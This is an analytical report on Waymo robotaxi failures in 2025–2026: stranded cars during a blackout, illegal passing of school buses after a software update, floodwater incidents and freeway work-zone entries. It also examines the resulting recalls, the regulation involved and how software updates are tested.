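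On 2 March a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo's managers, who apologised for the disruption and for being so hard to reach. The managers agreed that the city relied too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. According to SFCTA, they would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more staff available.

The city cannot regulate the cars, so it asked the CPUC to work with the DMV on requiring emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, rehearse with them, and update the plans whenever they added cars or territory. The update requirement is the most useful, because the DMV's rules let a company multiply its fleet without a permit amendment.

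The CPUC has been slow to act on this. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed on 4 September 2026 in the same proceeding, covers vehicle exemptions, reinstating permits, disclosure of ODDs and access to airports, but not emergency plans. The only issue left in the proceeding's first group is whether children may ride alone. The proceeding remains open.

After the blackout, the DMV told Reuters that it was discussing emergency response with Waymo and other companies and working on rules for remote drivers. The avoidance zones and the 30-second limit for answering emergency calls took effect in July 2026 and directly address the hotline problem. A 2024 state law had already called for both, so they were not simply a response to the blackout.

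### The next emergency

There seems to have been no later blackout on the same scale, so the new handling of dark signals has not had a comparable test on the road. Waymo's ability to manage a whole fleet was tested, with poor results, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic near the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling cars ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. A low battery is as ordinary as a dark signal, and a single car deals with it by driving to a charger, but dozens of cars in the same jam could not. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Lurie then contacted the state about the cars' part in the gridlock.

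Waymo had reduced its fleet ahead of a storm that November, but earthquakes come without a forecast. Koopman argued in *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators must demand proof that it can handle an earthquake.

An earthquake would be harder. In December the roads were intact, and most cars could probably still reach staff. A major earthquake could cut the phone network along with the power and leave debris in the streets. Broken gas lines could start fires, as the city pointed out, citing the 1906 earthquake, and fire engines and fleeing residents would need the same roads. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such disasters. That would help with a backlog but not with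 a lost connection, which probably caused the Wuhan stoppage.

A car that gets no reply still needs to clear the junction and park. According to Smith, a system should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4 if the car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. CBS News reported that most of the cars pulled over and parked in December. Regulators could check how reliably cars do this by having Waymo disconnect fifty of them on closed streets with dark signals, send a fire engine through and count how many are in its way.

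## School buses in Austin and the testing of software updates

Waymo's cars had a rule for school buses, just as they had one for dark traffic signals before the San Francisco blackout. An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out stop signs called stop arms while children get on or off. On an undivided road, drivers in both directions must wait until these signals are turned off. Between 2014 and 2023, other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses, according to NHTSA figures in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, after a software update, some of Waymo's cars stopped for buses and then drove past them while the signals were still on.

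### The video from Atlanta and the cameras in Austin

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, steered round the front of the bus close to children getting off, and drove away down the other side, past the stop arm. A phone video of this spread widely. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025) reports Waymo's account that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

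NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

The Austin school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses and mails a $300 fine to the owner of any car that illegally passes one. By October the cameras had recorded 12 violations by Waymos. On 29 October the district asked Waymo to pay its outstanding fines and fix the problem, and on 5 November Waymo wrote back that software updates were in place.

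Austin ISD's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after Waymo's letter. In one of these, on 14 November, a Waymo stopped for a student crossing in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Schools in Atlanta also asked for no rides during school hours, according to Education Week (2026).

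Waymo refused to suspend service. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company announced a recall on 5 December but still would not suspend service, maintaining that the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

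### The defect in recall 25E-084

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the defect to a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car would slow or stop for a school bus as it should. The software would then calculate that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path instead of staying stopped.

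The feature already existed, but the fault appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo had installed widely by mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and the new predictions made it far too quick to classify the vehicle as blocking a bus. The change broke the behaviour of another part of the program, which Waymo's engineers had not altered.

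Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then went past. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The five violations that alarmed the district happened while some cars still lacked the correction, so they are not evidence that it failed, although they do show that Waymo's letter of 5 November was premature.

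The defect accounts for only some of the violations on the district's list. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all from between 25 September and 14 November, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations unexplained. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) counts the 19 violations from the first day of school, 19 August, before Waymo had widely installed the faulty release. The filing also mentions "increased rates" of passing buses, so Waymo's vehicles were presumably already passing some buses before the defect. Fixing it could not have been expected to end the violations.

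### Violations after the correction

On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the correction, a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* (2025). The district recorded three more violations that month. Waymo had meanwhile brought two cars to a district car park, where staff provided seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported. Waymo said the session collected data on light patterns. That data would have taken time to reach the software, so the violations later in December are weak evidence of whether the session was useful.

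The 12 January 2026 incident had a different cause from the one in the recall. At 7:55 am a bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes each way and a turning lane. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that six vehicles passed the bus, including a car that had been waiting behind the Waymo.

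Correcting the software's priorities would not have prevented this, because the car had stopped and was waiting when a person gave it the wrong answer. During the blackout, remote staff answered too slowly, and Waymo has since tried to reduce the number of questions sent to them. In the school-bus case, a better remedy is to prevent a single "No" from sending the car past a bus that the software has detected, because waiting another minute does little harm.

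The table compares four of the incidents.

| Date and place | Arrangement | What the Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025, Atlanta | Car on a side street to the right of the bus | Stopped, then drove round the front and down the left side |
| 14 November 2025, Austin | Student crossing in front of the car | Stopped, then drove on with the student still in the road |
| 1 December 2025, Austin | Bus with its lights on for nearly a minute | Drove past |
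| 12 January 2026, Austin | Bus facing the other way on a five-lane road | Stopped, asked remote staff and drove on after a wrong answer |

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. It is also looking at a violation on 14 January, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). By then the public count of violations in Austin was at least 26.

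On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency kept its incident total confidential but said that most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025. The public record for Austin has 19 violations before that date and about seven after it, so NHTSA must have counted incidents that the district did not, probably from other cities or from Waymo's own records. News reports that month still gave Austin's total as 19, a figure that was a year out of date.

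The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two recalls on other matters. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned junctions where an officer directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Austin police had told Waymo a year earlier that its cars sometimes drove round officers and ignored their directions when the light was green.

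### A listed condition with the wrong behaviour

School buses were inside the ODD under either reading of omissions, and the law set out how cars must behave around them. Waymo's safety chief said in January that its cars encountered thousands of school buses every week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The cars failed to behave as required in some arrangements of bus, lane and traffic.

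Most protections against unlisted conditions do not help in this case. A car that meets something it cannot classify can slow down and ask for help, and a count of such events can warn the operator. Waymo's software recognised the bus and calculated that the car should move, so nothing would have registered as a surprise or triggered a fallback. Monitoring the operational design domain would not have helped either, because the car never left it.

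A known condition is much easier to test than an unknown one. Engineers can list the ways a car may meet a school bus. The bus may be facing the same way as the car, coming towards it or standing across a side street. The road may have two lanes, four, or four and a turning lane. The bus's signals may be amber, red with the arm out, red with the arm folding back, or off. Children may be on the kerb, in the road or out of sight, and another priority vehicle may or may not be nearby. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations, which a simulator could run many times before each release. The law adds a finite number of further details. In Texas, for example, drivers need not stop for a bus on the other side of a divided road.

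The district instead asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at school hours. This restricts the ODD by time of day and works even if no one knows the cause. It would also have removed more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo could fairly argue that many of its riders would then travel with human drivers, whom the district fines for about 7,000 illegal bus passes a year.

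Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires knowing how often each meets a stopped school bus, and neither Waymo nor the district has published those figures. The district pointed out that about 98 per cent of the drivers it fined in the autumn were not fined again, whereas Waymo kept committing violations. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its fines cover a whole fleet. It is still reasonable to criticise how Waymo learns, since a fleet that shares its software ought to repeat a mistake less often than thousands of separate drivers do.

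Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo knew of the defect and which cars still had it. It could have imposed a narrower restriction than the district requested by keeping only those cars out of service during school hours. The number withdrawn would have fallen each day as the correction reached more cars. A violation on 1 December showed that some cause remained, which made the district's full request much harder to refuse.

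### What an update can break

Robotaxi companies update their cars' software wirelessly, so a fleet's behaviour can change in days. Under UL 4600, developers should work out which safety claims a change affects, and the August release shows why this is difficult. An engineer who changes how the software predicts other road users would think first of lane changes and crossings. The change also affected how the cars behaved around school buses, because a rule about priority vehicles used the predictions as an input.

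Companies therefore use regression tests, which run a new version on situations the old version handled correctly and look for any the new one gets wrong. In some of these tests, engineers replay sensor recordings from past encounters and check what the new software would have done. These replays are realistic, but the other vehicles in them cannot react. If the new version waits longer than the original car did, the recorded car behind it will drive through it.

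In simulation, engineers can replace the recorded road users with models that respond to the vehicle, and they can vary a scene, for example by adding a second bus. The results depend on how realistic the models are. If a simulated bus always drives off after ten seconds, engineers won't learn what a Waymo does after waiting for a minute.

The criterion for passing a test matters as much as the scene. In many of these cases, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the buses and then set off again. The August release would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped. A better test would run until the bus had folded back its stop arm, and would fail any version that drove on before then. Waymo does not describe its tests in the recall filing, so it is unclear whether they missed the problem for this reason.

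Like its software, Waymo's remote staff need regression tests. Waymo could mix recorded clips with known answers into the questions they receive to measure how often they misread a school bus. If one answer in 200 is wrong, the software should not rely on a single answer.

### Release in stages

Giving a new version to a few cars first limits the damage from a frequent fault but is a poor way to find a rare one. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect came from the whole fleet over about seven weeks, or about 1.7 a week. If 5 per cent of the cars had run the August release for four weeks first, they would have been expected to receive about a third of a citation, and the chance of seeing none would have been above 70 per cent. The cars' own recordings would have captured more cases than the police did, but this would have helped only if someone was counting them.

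When an update corrects a fault, releasing it in stages also keeps cars with the old fault on the road for longer. The 12 days that Waymo took are defensible, because a hurried patch can add a new fault, but the delay is a reason to restrict the uncorrected cars until they are updated.

Monitoring has to continue after the last car is updated. A suitable safety performance indicator would be the number of times a Waymo passes an active stop arm per 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, measured separately for each software version and city. Waymo's cars record every encounter, so the company can calculate this rate without waiting to be fined.

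### How many clean weeks are enough

If a fleet commits ten violations a month before a correction, how long must it then go without a violation to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate has at least halved?

Half the old rate of ten violations a month is five. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet with that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of going 3/5 of a month, or 2.6 weeks, without a violation. Three weeks without one are therefore enough evidence, at that 5 per cent level, that the rate has fallen by more than half. If the operator's only evidence for the old rate is a single month with ten violations, that rate is uncertain, and the operator needs just over three weeks.

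A single violation after the correction lengthens the test but does not end it. The table gives the weeks of testing needed, treating the old rate of ten violations a month as known.

| Violations since the correction | Weeks to show the rate has halved | Weeks to show it has fallen by 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 13 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 21 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 27 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 34 |

The test is designed so that a correction that only halved the rate would have a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean run of 2.6 weeks. A correction that cut the rate by 90 per cent would still have only about a 55 per cent chance. Halving the rate is a low standard when children are crossing the road, and the third column is closer to what a school district would want.

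Violations should be counted per school week, and Austin had roughly five school weeks between 18 November 2025 and 14 January 2026, allowing for Thanksgiving and the winter break. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the district would have expected about eight violations, and it recorded six. Even if the correction had changed nothing, there would have been about a 30 per cent chance of six or fewer. Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement". It may have had better data from other cities, but Austin's public figures could not support the claim.

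The later record is much more favourable to Waymo. In November 2026 the company said it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, its cars went about twenty school weeks in Austin without a citation, when the old rate would have produced around thirty. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate there is now probably below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was. Bus drivers may have become more careful around Waymos, but that could hardly explain a fall of this size. Most likely, the recall's own remedy was not enough, and Waymo solved most of the problem with changes it made afterwards.

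### Rules for updates in Europe and the United States

UN Regulation 156 came into force in 2021 and applies in countries that have adopted it, including those of the European Union. Before a manufacturer can sell a car there, an approval authority must certify the manufacturer's system for managing software updates, and the certificate lasts three years. For every update, the manufacturer must record the versions involved, check that the software suits the cars that will receive it and assess whether it affects any function that the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement before release. If the installation of an over-the-air update is interrupted, the car must be able to return to the old version or to a safe state.

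These process rules would have required Waymo to ask whether its new prediction method affected how its cars obey traffic law, and to keep the answer on file, where an inspector could have read it later. They would not have ensured that the answer was right, because an engineer who did not see the link to school buses would have written that there was none.

American law does not require companies to get approval before updating their vehicles' software. Once a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify the owners and file a recall report that recounts how the defect was discovered and describes the remedy. Waymo owned all 3,067 cars and had already corrected them, so it had no other owners to notify and the recall consisted only of the report.

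NHTSA can demand much more once it is investigating. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on 24 November, Topka (2025) of the agency's defects office asked Waymo whether it would stop service at school hours and whether it planned a recall. Nine days later, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for every design change since March 2020 that might bear on school buses, the ODD in each area, the role of remote staff and the number of stopped buses each car had met. A company that fails to answer can face penalties of up to about $139 million. Regulation 156 would have required Waymo to keep this sort of information from the start, but NHTSA had to wait for a video before asking for it.

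EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that a company can keep updating. Waymo has a point, because Congress designed recalls for cars that owners must bring to a garage, and the word "recall" wrongly suggests that 3,067 taxis went back to the factory. But the public learned from the recall filing that the August release caused the fault, and the filing's completion date let NHTSA count incidents before and after the fix. Any replacement should still disclose the cause of the fault and the date the fix was completed, and should require a new entry each time the company changes the fix.

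## Flooded roads in 2026

Waymo reported a recall whose interim remedy changed only where and when its cars could drive, less than five months after its school-bus recall, which had changed how they drove.

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* (Pope and Salazar, 2026) reported that the flood swept the car into Salado Creek and that crews took days to recover it. About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo in the city, according to Electrek (2026).

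The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. According to Waymo's report, on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. Waymo doesn't specify what speed counts as higher or what caused the defect, whereas the school-bus filing traced the fault to a particular software release. The report's chronology starts on 20 April and omits the car stranded earlier that month, perhaps because that car was on a slower road.

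### A restriction filed as a remedy

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation" for all affected vehicles, excluding more conditions that raise the risk of meeting a flooded higher-speed road. Waymo enforced the new scope through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. The restriction therefore depends on both weather and road speed, so a 40 mph road beside a creek might be open on a dry day and closed when heavy rain is forecast. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

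AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) describes how such limits work from day to day. Waymo monitors forecasts, official alerts and live conditions. It can keep its cars out of areas where flash floods might occur and pause service across a city during intense rain. The company has not published how much rain or which type of alert triggers each step.

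The filing defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A car with the new limits no longer counts as the recalled product, even if its software would still drive slowly into the same water. In effect, Waymo treated the operational design domain as part of the product, just as it had treated the map as a recalled component after the utility pole crash. This is reasonable, because a driving system is only safe within its domain. But the remedy works only if the company knows a road is about to flood. Some news reports called it a software fix, which wrongly suggests that the cars would now stop for floodwater.

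NHTSA did not accept the restriction as a complete remedy. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), it marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. Waymo appears not to have published a final remedy, or a date for one, by late November.

### Atlanta, thirty days later

On 20 May a weather station in Atlanta's Old Fourth Ward recorded 4.27 inches of rain between 3:50 and 5:50 pm, according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). That averages about 54 millimetres an hour, more than ten times the threshold for heavy rain in ASAM's sample rule. An empty Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water near its headlights. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that this was the only car it had to recover and that "a handful" of others had been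 held up.

One of the others was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, whose 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped there for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself. Finally it got stuck under a bridge in the right lane, while other cars drove easily through shallower water in the left lane.

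The restriction had been in force for a month when it failed in Atlanta. Waymo said the empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert and before the company's other triggers had gone off, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. San Antonio should have been an easier case. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area on 20 April, but does not say whether they were issued before the car reached the water.

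Knudsen's journey also shows that the recall covered too little. Its restriction applied to higher-speed roads, but her car first got stuck in a car park. Weather controls don't help with flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main. The newspaper asked Waymo how its cars would respond to one, and the company did not answer.

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service. It then paused service in Texas because of forecasts alone, "out of an abundance of caution", it told the Associated Press (*Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, 2026). By the following week, the pauses had affected six southern cities: Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. Some reopened within days. Riders in San Antonio had been without service since late April, and CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) did not report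 its return until mid-September.

The period between San Antonio's first invited riders and its opening to everyone includes that pause, so the cars carried no passengers for nearly five of those months. Waymo said it used the time to make its weather alerts react faster and to improve how the cars detect floodwater and route around it. These changes may be part of the final remedy, but it is unclear whether they complete the recall.

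### What Waymo knew before the launches

Waymo's first commercial service ran in the Phoenix area, which is dry for most of the year, so its cars probably encountered few flooded roads per million miles there. But ABC15 Arizona's *Waymo temporarily suspends operations amid severe flash flooding in Metro Phoenix* reported that during a storm in 2025, viewers filmed Waymos stuck in several flooded places in Phoenix and Scottsdale, and the company halted service. The Copper Courier's *Waymo drives into flash flood, trapping passengers inside* (2025), a video published that October, shows a car that had entered a Scottsdale road with a strong current. Its passengers were trapped until rescuers arrived.

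Flooding was therefore a known hazard before Waymo carried its first riders in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026. Under ISO 21448, developers are supposed to test known hazardous scenarios, and Waymo may have done so for flooding. Its Safety Board can allow fewer miles in a wetter city, but there is no public record of what the board concluded about flooding in Texas or Georgia. The February launch announcement gave no limit for rain.

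Waymo's response to the San Antonio incident suggests that the earlier assessment was incomplete. It changed its maps and weather controls within a day, so it could probably have drawn up similar exclusions before the launch. According to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the company also said that before restarting, it would re-evaluate how its cars respond to flood-prone areas and severe weather alerts. It would have been better to do that before opening 60 square miles of the city, since the Phoenix floods had already given the company a reason to.

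A rain limit alone would not have been enough, because water depth also depends on the drains, the slope of the street and how much rain has already fallen. An operator expanding into a rainy city therefore needs a separate condition for standing water and a list of the streets where it collects.

### San Francisco on 18 November

Downtown San Francisco received 2.31 inches of rain on Wednesday 18 November, about half of what fell in Atlanta in two hours but the most for that date since 1918. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced its fleet beforehand. Mayor Daniel Lurie still counted at least five Waymos stuck on flooded streets. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am and resumed the next day.

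Some of the cars now made the opposite mistake. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes of Oak Street, and that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. Other cars stopped in the water. One was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Another, carrying a passenger, stopped at a flooded junction, and staff needed half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

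Outside commentators took the stalls as a sign that Waymo had not solved the problem. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggested that the problem might be harder than it appears. TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026) argued that Waymo seems to have chosen to stop its cars when in doubt, even if this blocks junctions. That is a plausible explanation for what happened on Oak Street, but Waymo has not confirmed it.

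### Choosing when to stop

Let *p* be the chance that water ahead of a car is too deep to cross, *D* the harm of driving into deep water and *S* the harm of stopping for water that the car could have crossed. Stopping is better when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *S*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *S*/(*S* + *D*).

Suppose *D*, the harm from driving into water that is too deep, is 1,000 units, and a needless stop on a quiet street does 1 unit of harm. The car should stop if there is more than about a 0.1 per cent chance that the water is too deep. On a 40 mph road a needless stop is more dangerous, because another driver may run into the car. If it does 20 units of harm there, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. A car that estimated the chance at 1 per cent would stop on the quiet street but drive on, perhaps slowly, on the faster road.

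This would produce the pattern in the recall, although Waymo has not explained why its software slowed the cars without stopping them. The reasoning is wrong if it ignores that deep water is also more dangerous on a fast road, where the car may enter at a higher speed. If *D* is 3,000 on such a road, the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent and the car should stop.

A faster car also has less time to decide. If a car takes half a second to react and can brake at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and 49 metres from 40 mph. At 40 mph it would have to recognise the water from more than twice as far away, in rain that can scatter the light from its laser sensors.

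A cautious threshold leaves cars blocking the street when a whole fleet uses it. If 800 cars each passed ten shallow puddles an hour, stopped needlessly at one puddle in a hundred and took half an hour to get moving again, they would make 80 needless stops an hour. About 40 cars would be standing in the street at any time. Halving the fleet would halve that number but not eliminate it, which is why Waymo was right to reduce its fleet on 18 November and why some cars still blocked the road. Stopping in the wrong place will also become more expensive, because California plans to start fining robotaxis that obstruct emergency vehicles in 2028, according to TuttoTech.

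Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the car needs a better estimate of the water's depth. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that cars generally lack equipment for estimating depth and struggle to do it precisely.

A detailed map might help a car estimate the depth of still water, because the surface is level. Argo AI's published maps recorded the height of the ground every 30 centimetres. A car with such a map that detected the water's edge 20 metres before the bottom of a dip with a 3 per cent slope could work out that the water was about 60 centimetres deep at the lowest point. The method would fail in a fast current or where the flood had washed away the road, so a car should use it to rule out crossing more readily than to permit it. The car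 could also watch how other vehicles fare, as Knudsen did under the bridge.

### Pausing the whole service

If service is paused in time, the cars don't each have to judge the water correctly. Waymo was using pauses before the recall, and stopped its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The table compares what was known before each storm with Waymo's response.

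| Storm | Information beforehand | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, 25 December 2025 | Flash flood warning | Paused because of the warning |
| Atlanta, 20 May 2026 | No official flood alert before cars got stuck | Paused after cars got stuck |
| Texas, late May 2026 | Forecast of severe storms | Paused on the forecast |
| San Francisco, 18 November 2026 | Storm tracked for hours | Reduced the fleet, then paused at about 11 am |
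| Bay Area, 23 November 2026 | Forecasts, high tides and official advice | Paused at 4 am, before the storm |

For the last of these, Waymo cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air) and "historic" king tides (the highest of the year), according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Including the tides was sensible because they can flood coastal streets even without heavy rain. In a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), the company wrote, "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." Lurie, who had spent days discussing the forecast with Waymo, said the city appreciated the decision.

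Pausing service carries some risk, since some of the stranded riders will travel with human drivers, who have far more injury crashes per mile in Waymo's comparison. That comparison combines all weather, so it does not show whether Waymo's cars keep their advantage in a storm. Pausing did less harm on 23 November because the city had already asked people to avoid unnecessary journeys. It would do more on an ordinary wet day. A company that paused for every forecast of heavy rain would be of little use in Houston or Atlanta.

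Waymo says none of its triggers for pausing service had gone off in Atlanta on 20 May. If so, no pause based on forecasts would have come early enough, but the cars themselves could trigger an earlier one. The first car to find deep water could close that street to the others at once, and a second report from another street within a few minutes could stop new trips across the city. Waymo's cars already share road changes through their maps, so this would be a modest extension. Staff would still have to bring in the cars already out, which took hours during the blackout.

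## Waymo on freeways, November 2025 to November 2026

Waymo can pause its service for storms because forecasters usually predict them. Road agencies also announce many freeway closures in advance, but Waymo's cars still drove into freeway work zones at least 16 times in 2026. That November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

### The launch and its evidence

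Waymo spent years preparing for freeways. Its 2018 permit for driverless testing covered highways with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. By autumn 2025 it had carried employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. On 12 November 2025 it began offering freeway trips to some members of the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the trips were available at any hour from the start.

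Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites millions of freeway miles, comprehensive testing and work with safety officials, but does not break the miles down by hour or mention roadworks. Waymo engineer Pierre Kreitmann acknowledged that critical events happen less often on freeways, so there are fewer chances to show how the cars handle them, according to CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report. Waymo therefore also used closed courses and simulation, but these cover only the situations that someone has thought to set up. Outsiders could not compare Waymo's freeway record with that of human drivers, because the company's published crash comparison leaves out freeways.

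The DMV had approved freeways for public service at least eight months before the launch. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the CPUC, reproduces the approved ODD, which covers "all roadway types", including freeways, at all speed limits and all hours. The only weather it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars "around certain road features" but does not list the restrictions. The document does not describe what the cars should do when a freeway lane is closed.

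### Thirteen entries in five weeks

The first known entries into work zones were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo states in its recall filing that the cars drove past ramp closure signs into work zones that the road agency had planned in advance. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operations handled closures.

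Despite this, on 18 May seven Waymos in the Bay Area entered lanes where construction was under way, this time by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the open one. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were probably in one of them, on Highway 101. He told Johns (2026, *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*) that the car tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and sped up despite signs and lights. Police followed it until it left the freeway.

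The committee met the next day and halted freeway driving again. The pause covered all four areas with freeway service, including Miami, where Waymo had introduced it that month. On 8 June the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all those with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways with nobody aboard. None of the 13 entries had caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

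### How the software chose the closed lane

Waymo gives two causes in the filing. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it "inappropriately" prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. A closed lane is often the emptiest on the road, so software steering around a slow lorry can rate it as the safest path.

The two causes can also combine, as a simple model shows. Let *C* be the estimated penalty for staying in the current lane, *P* the penalty for entering a closed lane, and *q* the chance that the software assigns to the next lane being closed. If the next lane has no traffic, the car moves over when *C* is greater than *q* × *P*. If *C* is 2 and *P* is 100, the car enters the lane whenever the software puts the chance of a closure below 2 per cent. Raising *P* to 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.2 per cent. But if the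 software has missed the cones and signs altogether, *q* is close to zero and even a very large *P* makes no difference.

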